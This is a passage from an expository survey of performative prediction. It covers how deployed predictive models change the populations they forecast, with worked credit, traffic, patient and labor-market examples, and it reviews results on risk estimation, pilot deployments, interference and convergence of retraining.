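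Such populations are worst cases. For two equally common groups with normally distributed features, the paper gives an exact formula for the accuracy lost. If the groups' averages are four standard deviations apart, the best classifier is right 97.7% of the time. Misjudging how far people can move by half a standard deviation lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and misjudging it by a full one lowers accuracy by 5.7. With many features, however, small errors in estimating how hard each one is to change can add up to a large error in the total movement. In the paper's examples, the loss of accuracy rises quickly toward 50 percentage points as the number of features grows.

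One remedy is to choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk over a set of plausible costs. If the bank is confident that applicants can gain between 18 and 22 points, a cutoff of 618 makes no errors for any gain in that range. If it knows only that the gain is between 15 and 25 points, no cutoff avoids errors across the whole range. The evaluator therefore wants the narrowest set that still contains the true cost. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) applies the same approach to distribution maps in general, minimizing the worst-case risk over every map within a chosen distance of the assumed one.

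### Predictions that change outcomes

In strategic classification, people change their features and the true labels stay the same. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, begin with the opposite case, in which a prediction changes a person's outcome but not their features. The outcome Y and the prediction h are each either 1 or −1. Deployment changes the probability that Y = 1 for a person with features x as follows:

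- If the model predicts 1, the probability P becomes a₁P + a₂.
- If the model predicts −1, the probability P becomes a₃P + a₄.

With a₁ = a₃ = 1 and a₂ = a₄ = 0, nobody responds. The evaluator has to know these four constants but not P. The share of wrong predictions after deployment is then

PR(h) = (1 − a₂) P(h = 1) − a₁ P(Y = 1, h = 1) + a₃ P(Y = 1, h = −1) + a₄ P(h = −1)

Every probability on the right refers to the old population, so the evaluator can estimate it from old data. Replacing each probability with the corresponding sample frequency gives what Kirev and colleagues call the performative empirical risk. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible samples is PR(h).

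One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a patient's disease will progress. A pessimistic prediction causes stress, which makes progression more likely, while an optimistic one has no effect. They set a₁ = 1 − a, a₂ = a, a₃ = 1 and a₄ = 0, so that a share a of the patients who would have recovered despite a pessimistic prediction now get worse. Let a = 0.2, and suppose that the model predicts progression for half of the patients. In the old data, 35% of all patients had a pessimistic prediction and got worse, and 10% had an optimistic prediction and got worse. The ordinary error is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The deployed error is

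0.8 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.22

The calculation is again an ordinary query, since it assigns each old record an expected loss between 0 and 1. The table shows these losses. Its last column uses the same frequencies from the old records for a traffic model in which 1 means a busy road. In that model, a forecast of heavy traffic reduces its probability by a fifth, and a forecast of light traffic makes a tenth of the clear roads busy (a₁ = 0.8, a₂ = 0, a₃ = 0.9, a₄ = 0.1).

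| Prediction and old outcome | Share of records | Ordinary loss | Expected loss, patients | Expected loss, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted 1, outcome 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Predicted 1, outcome −1 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Predicted −1, outcome 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted −1, outcome −1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The prediction error for patients falls because 3% get worse as predicted when they would otherwise have recovered, while the traffic model's error rises because drivers act against its forecasts. The old data are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the constants the evaluator assumed.

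The method depends on the shift being linear in P. The evaluator sees only one outcome per patient, not P, but the outcome equals P on average, so it can replace P in a linear formula without introducing bias. If the new probability depended on P², the evaluator would need more than one outcome for patients with the same features, or a separate estimate of P.

Kirev and colleagues use the estimate to prove that any class of classifiers that is PAC-learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable under a known linear shift. A class is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm, given enough data, will with high probability find a classifier whose error is close to the lowest in the class. Their algorithm picks the classifier with the lowest performative empirical risk. In the patient example, the main term of their error bound is the same as it would be without a response,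 so the known shift makes learning no harder by this measure. The bound also holds for every classifier in the class at once, so it covers adaptive choices within the class.

The experiments used 5,000 artificial records, credit data from a Kaggle competition, and 2018 census data from California, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. When the response was weak, the method was about as accurate as ordinary training, and its advantage grew as the response became stronger. In some of the strongest settings, its accuracy approached 100% because it learned to make predictions that the simulated response always made true.

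The researchers simulated all of these shifts with the same formula and constants that they gave the method. For the credit and income data, they also had to estimate each person's original probabilities with a separate model. The results therefore show that the method can exploit a known response, not that real borrowers or workers respond linearly.

### Reweighting old records

An evaluator can sometimes account for changes in both features and outcomes by reweighting the old records. Suppose first-time borrowers are 10% of past applicants, but the bank knows that they will be 30% of applicants under a new model. Each past first-time borrower should then get a weight of 3, and every other past applicant a weight of 7/9. If the model's error is 0.30 on first-time borrowers and 0.10 on everyone else, its overall error is 0.12 on past applicants and 0.16 after deployment.

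The weight is the density ratio, a record's probability (or density) in the new population divided by that in the old one. Multiplying each old record's loss by this ratio and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the performative risk. This requires every record that can occur in the new population to be possible in the old one, since weighting can't make up for absent records. The evaluator also has to know the ratio in advance, because there is no sample of the new population from which to estimate it.

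Large ratios make the estimate less reliable because a few heavily weighted records can dominate the average. If no ratio exceeds M, the weighted loss lies between 0 and M rather than 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality requires M² times as many records for the same margin. With M = 3, the evaluator needs 90,000 records to get the margin that 10,000 would give without weights. The typical error grows more slowly than this worst-case bound, at most in proportion to √M, because the variance of the weighted loss is at most M times the performative risk.

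Kirev and colleagues also prove a learning theorem for this method. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier with the lowest weighted error on n old records has a performative risk that exceeds the lowest in the class by at most

2M · R + (4 + 2√2) · M · √(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

R measures how well the class can fit random labels, and shrinks like 1/√n for any learnable class. Both terms are then proportional to M/√n, so the sample must again grow with M² to keep the bound fixed. The corrected version of the paper adds the condition that the ratio for a record may depend on the classifier only through the classifier's decision on that record. Without this condition, one step of the original proof was wrong. The condition matters when an evaluator chooses from a whole class, but it isn't needed for testing one classifier fixed in advance.

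The credit-score cutoff shows why reweighting can't replace the record-by-record method. Applicants who were up to 20 points short all end up at the cutoff. If 1% of past applicants had each score from 600 to 620, 21% of applicants will now score exactly 620, up from 1%, so M is at least 21. If scores vary continuously, the new population has a spike that the old one didn't have, and no density ratio exists. Moving each old record to its new position works in both cases.

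### What old data cannot settle

An evaluator usually knows the response only roughly. Suppose each of the four constants in the linear shift lies in a known interval, and the widths of these intervals add up to w. Kirev and colleagues prove that a classifier chosen using the midpoints has excess risk of at most w plus a sampling error that vanishes as the holdout grows. They also prove that for any learning algorithm, there is a population and a set of constants within the intervals for which the excess risk is at least w/4 with probability at least ½, however much old data the algorithm has.

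A version of the patient example shows why. Suppose all patients have the same features and half of them got worse in the past. The evaluator knows that a₂ = 0.2, a₃ = 0.9 and a₄ = 0, but knows only that a₁ is between 0.6 and 0.8, so w = 0.2. Predicting recovery for everyone gives an error of 0.45. Predicting progression gives an error of 0.8 − a₁/2, which is 0.40 if a₁ = 0.8 and 0.50 if a₁ = 0.6. The better prediction therefore depends on a₁, which has no effect on the old data. Whichever prediction the algorithm chooses, its error is 0.05, or w/4, higher than the other prediction's for one of these two values of a₁. An algorithm that tosses a coin still makes the wrong choice half the time.

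If w is 0.2 and the holdout already has a margin of 0.01, enlarging the holdout would help little. The evaluator would do better to narrow the intervals, which requires data on how people respond.

### Fitting a response model

*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) combines an assumed form of response with data from trial deployments. The evaluator first chooses a family of possible responses with a few unknown parameters, such as "every applicant can raise their score by up to b points." The evaluator then deploys a range of randomly chosen models and estimates the parameters from the resulting data. Finally, the evaluator computes which model has the lowest performative risk under the fitted response, without further deployments.

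For the credit-score cutoff, the evaluator can estimate b by counting applicants at the cutoff. If 12% of applicants score at the cutoff during a trial, and 12% of past applicants scored within 20 points below it, then b is about 20. This works only if the assumed family is right. If some applicants can gain 40 points and others none, a single value of b may match the count at one cutoff but not at another.

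Lin and Zrnic prove that the chosen model's excess performative risk is at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk calculated with the response the family would fit given unlimited data. The statistical error comes from fitting that response to a finite sample, and typically shrinks like 1/√n. The factor of 2 arises because a wrong response can make the chosen model look better than it is and the best model look worse.

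They illustrate the method with a coin whose probability of heads is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the forecast, between 0 and 1. The evaluator wrongly assumes that the probability is 0.5 + βθ. With forecasts spread evenly over the range and unlimited data, the fitted β is μ + 0.75η. For μ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, this gives β = 0.25, and the method chooses θ = 0.75, with a true performative risk of 0.219. The optimal forecast is θ = 1, with a risk of 0.200. The wrong response model raises the risk by 0.019, and more trial data would not remove this gap. An evaluator who ignored the response and kept forecasting 0.5 would have a risk of 0.250, so using the wrong model still gives more than half of the possible reduction in risk.

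The theorem also covers a population in which most people follow the assumed response and a share p behave arbitrarily. For a loss between 0 and 1, their behavior adds at most 4p to the excess risk. If 5% of applicants behave arbitrarily, this limit is 0.20, which is too loose to be useful to a bank whose risks are all close to 0.20.

Simulations in the same paper show the pattern the theorem predicts. In one, people changed their features at a cost, and the evaluator assumed that the cost grew with the square of the change. When the assumption was correct, the excess risk fell quickly toward zero. When the true exponent was 2.5 or 3, it fell quickly at first, then leveled off above zero. A method with no response model kept improving, but slowly. The evidence supports using a rough response model when trial data are scarce, and relying on it less as data accumulate. Lin and Zrnic add that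 a poor model can be unfair, for instance if it is too coarse to represent some demographic groups.

An evaluator who has no good guess about the form of the response can use a method that doesn't assume one. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) instead uses the structure of the loss function, which is usually known even when the response isn't, and assumes that the performative risk is sufficiently regular. The guarantee is weaker, because the method converges to a point where the performative risk is nearly flat, which may not be its lowest point.

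## What a pilot deployment can and cannot show

An evaluator who can't calculate how people will respond to a model can deploy it to some of them first. A pilot limits the harm that a bad model can do, and it produces data on real responses. But the pilot group has already reacted to the model, and the evaluator has to generalize from that group to a wider population that hasn't.

### Two groups that may react

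*Performative Learning Theory*, by Julian Rodemann, Unai Fischer-Abaigar, James Bailie and Krikamol Muandet, studies this problem using the example of a routing app. A company tests a new traffic model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. Drivers avoid roads where the app predicts congestion, so the forecasts change the records the company collects during the pilot. The company then retrains the model on those records.

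The pilot group, the wider population or both may react to the forecasts. While only pilot drivers see them, only those drivers' data change, and the company needs to know how well the retrained model would predict drivers who have never seen a forecast. After the release everyone reacts, and the company needs to know the model's risk on a population that the model has changed.

When only the pilot group reacts to a model, retraining on the pilot's data can make the model worse for the rest of the population. In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, the evaluator fits θ = 0.2 to old tosses, uses it in a pilot and refits to the pilot's tosses, which gives θ = 0.24. On coins outside the pilot, the refitted model has a slightly higher risk than the original, 0.2116 compared with 0.2100.

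The theory also allows tomorrow's population to depend on today's as well as on the model, following an extension that Brown, Hod and Kalemaj published in 2022. A transition map replaces the distribution map:

D_t = Tr(D_{t−1}, θ_t)

Suppose past defaults damage applicants' credit records, so each year's default rate is halfway between last year's rate and 0.15 + 0.5θ. A bank with a default rate of 20% switches to the forecast θ = 0.30. The default rate rises to 25% after one year and 27.5% after two, and it approaches 30%. The forecast's risk rises from 0.17 on past applicants to 0.19 in the first year and approaches 0.21. A one-year pilot would therefore show only half of the increase in risk, even if every applicant took part.

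### The bound for a retrained model

Rodemann and colleagues bound the excess risk of a model retrained on a reacting sample. This is the model's risk on the original population minus the lowest risk that any model has there. They assume that the sample began as n independent draws and that the loss is smooth and strongly convex. They also assume that a change of one unit in either the current population or the model moves the next population by at most ε. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the excess risk of the Tth model is at most the sum of three terms:

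- Sampling term: L · (ln(c₁/δ) / (c₂n))^(1/ν)
- Response term: L · a · G · (m/n)^(1/p) · diam
- Fitting term: (2FL/√n) · (12C + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

The sampling term allows for chance differences between the original sample and its population. L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and ν is the number of dimensions of a data point. Halving this term takes 2^ν times as much data, which is 16 times for four dimensions and about 270 million times for 28. The fitting term is the usual allowance for error from choosing the best-fitting model from a large class. C measures how rich the class is, and F is the size of the largest prediction.

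The response term is new. It depends on the response rate m/n, where n is the sample size and m is the largest number of people in the sample whose data change in any one round. The largest possible distance between two data points is diam, and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance, with p = 1 for the earth mover's distance. If m of the n records change, at most a fraction m/n of the probability mass moves, and none of it moves farther than diam. The constant a limits how far the best-fitting model moves per unit change in the data. A larger sample shrinks the other two terms, but the response term shrinks only if the response rate falls.

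The factor G adds up the changes over successive rounds. Suppose the data moved by some distance in the last round. The next round can carry over up to ε times that distance. Refitting also moves the model by up to a times the distance, which can move the data by another εa times as much. Each round's movement is therefore at most g = ε(1 + a) times the previous one, and

G = 1 + g + g² + … + g^(T−2) = (g^(T−1) − 1) / (g − 1)

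For the first model G is zero, because nobody has reacted yet.

| g = ε(1 + a) | G after 1 round of reactions | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 13.2 | 113 |

The response term grows exponentially with the number of rounds when g is above 1, linearly when g equals 1, and levels off when g is below 1. When the bound grows exponentially, the model's error may not. No population can move farther than diam, so after enough rounds the bound exceeds any risk the model could have.

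Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing people and learning from them. A job center that uses a model to help more of its clients also changes more of the records the model learns from. This trade-off is a good reason for caution, but an upper bound on the error can't show that the actual error grows. In the coin pilot, the reaction increased the error by only 0.0016.

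The bound is loose partly because it is calculated as if everyone who responds moves as far as possible. In the earlier example, 10% of applicants raised their reported income by $3,000, which moved the population by $300. If incomes range from zero to $200,000, the bound with p = 1 allows for a movement of $20,000.

### When the pilot group and the population react in opposite ways

After a full release the population reacts too, and the bound gains another term that grows with the population's response rate, s. The company may then want to limit the generalization gap, which is the model's risk on the population after it reacts minus its risk on the sample after it reacts. The theory limits how far each group can move but not in which direction, so the bound has to cover the case where the sample's reaction lowers the model's risk as much as possible and the population's reaction raises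 it as much as possible.

In the worst case of the routing example, San Francisco drivers trust the app and make its forecasts come true, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite. Retraining on the pilot data then increases the model's confidence in a pattern that the release will reverse. The paper calls this an "empirical echo chamber."

Rodemann and colleagues advise the company to keep the model it fitted before anyone reacted and to use the later rounds to estimate the response rate. This approach gives the tightest guarantee, and the coin example shows when it also gives the better model. The pilot coins have ε = 0.2, and the table lists each model's performative risk for three possible responses in the wider population.

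| Response in the wider population | First model, θ = 0.2 | Refitted model, θ = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the pilot (ε = 0.2) | 0.194 | 0.189 |
| None (ε = 0) | 0.210 | 0.212 |
| Opposite (ε = −0.2) | 0.226 | 0.235 |

The estimated risk of the refitted model from the pilot is 0.189. If the population reacts in the opposite way to the pilot group, the true risk is 0.235. Keeping the first model limits that loss, but it gives up a small improvement if the population reacts as the pilot group did. Keeping it is therefore best for an evaluator who has no idea whether the two groups will react alike.

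The evaluator often has some idea of how the population would react. If the pilot group is a large random sample and people respond independently of one another, the group will react much as the population would, so its new data are an ordinary sample from the population that the model would produce. The worst case requires an unrepresentative pilot group, or people whose responses depend on how many others are using the model. Both problems affect the routing pilot. The theorem assumes independent draws from the whole population, but San Francisco drivers are not a random sample of Bay Area drivers. Traffic on a road also depends on everyone who uses it.

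### The response rate among German job seekers

The paper illustrates its bounds with German labor market records from 1975 to 2017. Employment offices in many countries predict which job seekers will stay unemployed for a long time and offer training to those at high risk. If the training helps them find work sooner, the predictions turn out to be wrong.

One part of the study follows n = 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, m = 1,816 of them had a change in at least one recorded feature, which gives a response rate of 3.02%. The paper's upper limit on the population's response rate is

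s < m/n + q · √((m/n)(1 − m/n) / n)

where q is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The square root is about 0.0007, so the limit is 0.0302 + 0.0011 = 0.0313, or about 3.1%.

This margin covers only sampling error. The people and the changes in their records are real, but the study has no record of predictions made at the time. It counts every change as a response to a model, although some of these people may have found jobs without help. The 3% figure therefore does not measure how job seekers respond to predictions.

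An evaluator who runs several rounds can pool them by dividing the total number of responses by nT. If the response rate stays at 3%, four rounds halve the margin, from about 0.0011 to about 0.0006. But the proof treats the rounds as independent, and the same people take part in each one. If the same 3% respond every time, the three extra rounds provide no new information about the population.

For a logistic regression refitted after the 14 days, Rodemann and colleagues report with 95% confidence that the generalization gap is at most about 0.3 nats, the unit of logistic loss. This gap is the difference in loss between the original population and the sample after it has reacted. Sampling accounts for about 0.01 of the bound and the response for 0.29. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 nats, so a possible gap of 0.3 is large.

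The figure is best read as an illustration. The calculation sets ε equal to the response rate and both sampling constants to 1, without estimating any of them. It also appears to depart from the formula in the paper's proof, which raises the sampling term to the power 1/4, not 1/2, and multiplies both terms by the Lipschitz constant. With the same inputs, that formula gives about 0.20 + 0.95 = 1.15 nats.

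The other part of the study combines real records for 41,585 job seekers with simulated training. The researchers assigned training to between 1% and 50% of them, starting with those at highest predicted risk, and assumed that everyone who received it found a job. The bound rises as more people receive training. By the paper's formulas, the response term alone is 5.6 nats when 1% receive training and about 40 nats when half do. An employment office can't use values this large to judge how well its model will work, but they show how the guarantee weakens as the response rate rises.

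### Testing whether predictions cause the change

An evaluator needs a comparison group to measure how much of the change in a population the model caused. Ordinary drift detectors can show that the data have changed but not why, and the choice of remedy depends on the cause. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that retraining may not work when the model causes the drift, because each update can bring more.

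In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a test that an evaluator can run before training a model. The evaluator assigns predictions at random, acts on them and compares the outcomes. For example, a bank could give a random half of its applicants a low-risk forecast and the other half a high-risk one, and charge each group the matching interest rate. Without random assignment, applicants with high-risk forecasts would default more often even if the forecasts had no effect, because the forecasts reflect real differences between people.

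If the default rates under the two forecasts are α₀ and α₁, the paper estimates the minimum number of people per group as

N = 3.84 · S(2 − S) / (2(α₀ − α₁)²), where S = α₀ + α₁

The constant 3.84 is the critical value of a chi-squared test at the 5% level. Distinguishing default rates of 20% and 25% takes about 540 applicants per group, and distinguishing 20% from 21% takes about 12,500. These estimates are low because the formula sets the expected test statistic equal to the critical value, so a pilot of that size detects a real difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many applicants.

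For any budget, some effects are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these cases regions of indistinguishability. They found no dataset made for studying performative effects, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random positions on the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The full data showed an effect for men's items but not for women's. With random samples of 100,000, the test detected the effect for men's items 52% of the time. This result shows how hard small effects are to detect, but it doesn't show how common performative effects are, because a position on a page isn't a prediction.

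A negative result can be misleading because the test relies on predictions affecting everyone in a similar way. Suppose a high-risk forecast raises the default rate by five percentage points among first-time borrowers and lowers it by five points among an equal number of other borrowers. The two effects cancel out in the overall default rate, so the test detects neither. Random assignment is also unacceptable for some decisions, such as whether a patient receives palliative or curative care.

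Random predictions test whether a model changes people's outcomes. A model can also change who turns up, which Fybish and Susnjak call covariate shift. Gower-Winter and colleagues built CheckerBoard to detect this. It divides a feature, such as payment size, into bands and gives every case in a band the same prediction, whatever a trained model would predict. After a set number of cases, it swaps the predictions. If the predictions attract or deter similar cases, the number of cases in each band will rise or fall in step with the swaps, while there is no reason for drift with outside causes to follow that schedule.

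CheckerBoard reliably detected strong effects in artificial data streams of 100,000 cases. It did worse when the effects were weak, the swaps were frequent or a trained model handled most of the cases. It also indicated an effect in up to 20% of the runs that had none. The tests used a significance level of 1%, so a positive result is weaker evidence than that level suggests, although the researchers describe the false positive rate as low.

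### When people affect one another

A randomized trial assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the treatment that person receives. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the same property locality in models of how predictions affect outcomes. Under locality, a change to the predictive model does not affect a person's outcome if it changes only other people's predictions. Statisticians call violations of this assumption interference.

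Suppose 10,000 drivers use a main road, and a side road can hold 1,000 cars. An app predicts that the side road will be clear and sends its users there. In a 1% pilot, 100 drivers switch, the side road stays clear and every forecast is correct. After a full release, all 10,000 switch, the side road jams and every forecast is wrong. Choosing the pilot drivers at random wouldn't prevent this, and neither would running the pilot in a larger city with the same proportions. This is the theory's worst case, in which the pilot group fulfills the forecasts and the population negates them. It arises even though the drivers don't differ and every user follows the app in both cases.

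Comparing people with and without the app can even give an estimate with the wrong sign. *Minimax-Optimal Static Estimators under Interference* (Delarue and Lobel, 2026) gives an example with five people, who could be drivers. Each driver's outcome starts at 1 and falls by ½ for every other driver who has the app, but the driver's own app has no effect on it.

| Drivers with the app | Outcome with the app | Outcome without it | Apparent benefit |
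|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 2 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 3 | 0 | −½ | ½ |
| 4 | −½ | −1 | ½ |
| 5 | −1 | – | – |

In every trial that includes both users and nonusers, the app appears to raise a driver's outcome by ½. But giving it to all five drivers lowers everyone's outcome from 1 to −1. The app appears to help because drivers are harmed by neighbors who use it, and each user has one fewer such neighbor than each nonuser.

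More data from the same trial wouldn't correct this. *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?* (2025) points out that an experiment reveals outcomes under only one allocation of the treatment. A single period with 100 people has 2^100 possible allocations, and without further assumptions, the outcomes under one don't determine the outcomes under the others.

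Delarue and Lobel ask what an experimenter who knows only the maximum strength of the interference should do. They consider estimates that weight each person's outcome based only on whether that person received the treatment. Suppose outcomes range from −1 to 1, each person has d neighbors, and treating one neighbor can change a person's outcome by at most δ. In a trial with equal groups, once δ reaches 2/d, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is zero whatever the data. The five drivers are exactly at this limit, with d = 4 and δ = ½. In large trials with strong interference and unequal groups, the best estimate of this kind ignores the smaller group, which in a 1% rollout is everyone who received the treatment.

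Their analysis also implies that once δ exceeds 1/d, a full rollout can give a smaller worst-case error than a trial, because there are no untreated people to complicate the measurement. The experimenter still has to use prior knowledge to estimate what would have happened without the treatment. An evaluator who wants only the performative risk doesn't need that comparison, but a full rollout exposes everyone to the model, which the pilot was supposed to avoid.

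Some designs reduce interference without a full release. In cluster randomization, the evaluator gives the model to whole groups of people who mostly affect one another, such as all drivers in a town. The result can resemble a full release within that town, but 10,000 drivers in four towns provide only four largely independent observations of how a town responds. A switchback design turns the model on and off for everyone in alternating periods. This works poorly when the population's behavior depends on its past, because each period's data still reflect the period before.

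An evaluator can also increase the rollout in stages and compare users at each stage with users at the next. For the five drivers, this reveals the harm that each trial misses, because users' outcomes fall from 1 to ½ to 0 as more people get the app. But the comparison gives no warning if the response has a threshold. On the side road, forecasts would be perfect at rollouts of 1%, 2% and 5%, because the road doesn't fill until 10% of drivers have the app.

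## Retraining on the data a model has caused

Once a model is in full use, many organizations retrain it on new data, either on a schedule or whenever accuracy drops. If the old model caused the drop by changing the population, the new model will change the population again, making its own training data out of date. Retraining can still settle on a stable model if the population responds weakly enough to changes in the model.

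### Repeated risk minimization

Perdomo and colleagues study an idealized form of retraining called repeated risk minimization. The evaluator deploys a model, waits for the population to respond, finds the model with the lowest risk on the new population, and deploys that one:

θₜ₊₁ = the model θ with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

The procedure is idealized because each refit uses the whole population instead of a sample.

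In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, the best model for the tosses while θ is in use is 0.2 + 0.2θ. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching the stable model, 0.25. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 0.25. With 10,000 tosses per round, the margin of error would be about 0.009, so the step from 0.24 to 0.248 would be hard to tell from chance.

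When the bank forecasts a default rate of θ, the rate after deployment is 0.15 + 0.5θ, so each round of retraining halves the gap between the forecast and its stable value, 0.30. The table shows the bank's forecasts, starting from the original 0.10.

| Forecast in use | Its risk after deployment | Refitted forecast | Risk of the refitted forecast on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1700 | 0.20 | 0.1600 |
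| 0.20 | 0.1900 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.25 | 0.2000 | 0.275 | 0.1994 |
| 0.275 | 0.2050 | 0.2875 | 0.2048 |

Retraining leads toward a stable model, but a stable model is not always a good one. Each time the bank refits its model, the risk falls on the data it already has, then rises after deployment to above its level before the refit. If the bank recorded only the gain from each refit, it would report four improvements, even though its risk after deployment rose from 0.17 to 0.2075.

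When drivers respond by R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ, retraining produces Morgenstern's endless chain, and forecasts that start at 20% alternate between 20% and 80%. If the drivers reacted half as strongly, with R(ŷ) = 0.75 − 0.5ŷ, the forecasts would run 20%, 65%, 42.5%, 53.75%, alternately below and above 50% but closer to it each time.

### Why a weak response is enough

The 2020 theorem makes three assumptions. The distribution map has sensitivity ε, the loss is γ-strongly convex in θ, and the slope of the loss in θ changes by at most β when a data point moves by one unit. If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model θ_S, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the speed as

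‖θₜ − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ_S‖

The proof compares two possible deployments, θ and θ′, that are a distance d apart. Let G(θ) be the best model for the population that θ produces.

1. The two populations are at most εd apart, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. At G(θ), the risk on the first population has a slope of zero, because G(θ) is its minimum. Switching to the second population changes the slope at that point by at most βεd. This follows from the same argument about moving grains of sand that bounded the deployment shift.
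3. Strong convexity makes the slope change by at least γ for each unit of distance in θ. A point where the slope is at most βεd is therefore within βεd/γ of the second population's minimum, which is G(θ′).

The two refitted models are thus at most (εβ/γ)d apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning it brings any two different models closer together. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would leave the distance between them unchanged. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is one, and taking θ′ = θ_S gives the formula above.

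For the coin, γ and β are both 2, so the factor equals ε, which is 0.2, and this matches the sequence exactly. Reducing the distance to the stable point from 0.25 to less than 0.001 takes four rounds at that factor, but 53 rounds at a factor of 0.9. The drivers who respond by 1 − ŷ have ε = 1, which is at the limit γ/β.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail without strong convexity, without the limit on how the slope changes, or with ε at or above γ/β. Their example without strong convexity has a loss of βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes every outcome y equal to εθ. If θ = 0.1 is deployed, outcomes are positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes outcomes negative, so the next refit gives 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. This happens even if ε is one millionth. θ = 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by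 starting there.

The jumps occur because a linear loss has its minimum at one end of the range, and a tiny change in the outcomes can switch it to the other end. Adding a curved penalty, (γ/2)θ², prevents this. The refitted model becomes −(εβ/γ)θ, so with β = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, retraining goes from 1 to −0.1 to 0.01. The penalty slightly changes the loss being minimized, so the stable model is the one for the penalized loss, which in this example is still zero.

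### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation based on 18,357 real credit records from a Kaggle competition, chosen so that about 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. Each record had 10 features, scaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The simulated applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had.

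The bank used logistic regression to predict default. Each applicant wanted the lowest possible predicted risk, but the cost of changing features grew with the square of the change. The best response has a simple form:

new feature = old feature − ε × the model's weight on that feature

Everyone therefore shifts by the same amount, and ε in this formula also bounds the sensitivity of the distribution map. If ε is 100 and the model gives a feature a weight of 0.01, every applicant moves by one standard deviation on that feature. The changes don't affect who defaults. The researchers treated the 18,357 records as the whole population, so there was no sampling error.

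Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. In a version with only two features, the retrained models oscillated when ε was large. The theorem guarantees convergence only when ε is below γ/β. The penalty in the loss set γ at about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so this limit was at most 0.027. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 was below it.

A second study with the same simulator suggests that the limit can be very cautious. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) measured how fast two other methods approached the stable model when ε was 100, about 10,000 times the theoretical limit. They found the stable model by running repeated risk minimization until it converged, so full retraining evidently worked even at that value. The theorem has to cover the most damaging response of a given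 size, but the simulated applicants all respond in one regular way. Real applicants may be less regular, so the simulation is weaker evidence that a bank can ignore the limit than that the limit can be loose.

### Samples and deployment schedules

In practice, each refit uses a fresh sample from the population that results from using the current model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining on these samples ends up within δ of the stable model if ε is below γ/(2β) and each sample is large enough. The required size is of order (1/(εδ))ᵐ, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where m is the number of dimensions of a data point. Halving δ therefore multiplies the sample size by about 2ᵐ. The credit records have 10 features and an outcome, so m is 11 and halving δ requires about 2,000 times as many applicants.

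This requirement comes from the method of proof, which requires the sample to be close to the population in earth mover's distance. When data points have many dimensions, that takes an enormous sample. Refitting a model well takes only accurate averages of the loss and its slope, which a far smaller sample can provide.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided the exponential requirement by analyzing stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each data point instead of refitting it. The evaluator can deploy the model after every adjustment (greedy deployment) or make many adjustments on data from the model in use before deploying the result (lazy deployment). Both methods converge to the stable model when ε is less than γ/β.

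Suppose the evaluator wants the average squared distance from the stable model to be at most δ. Greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ data points and the same number of deployments. For lazy deployment, let the number of data points collected after the kth deployment grow like k^α. The evaluator then needs about 1/δ^(1/α) deployments and 1/δ^((α+1)/α) data points. (The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prints the number of lazy deployments as 1/δ^α, which would mean that faster-growing batches require more deployments. The exponent for data points here follows from the original paper's theorem, since its corollary also appears to contain a misprint.)

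The next table gives these orders of magnitude for δ = 0.0001, a typical distance of 0.01, and leaves out constant factors.

| Schedule | Deployments | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, batches growing like k | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy, batches growing like k² | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy, batches growing like k⁴ | 10 | 100,000 |

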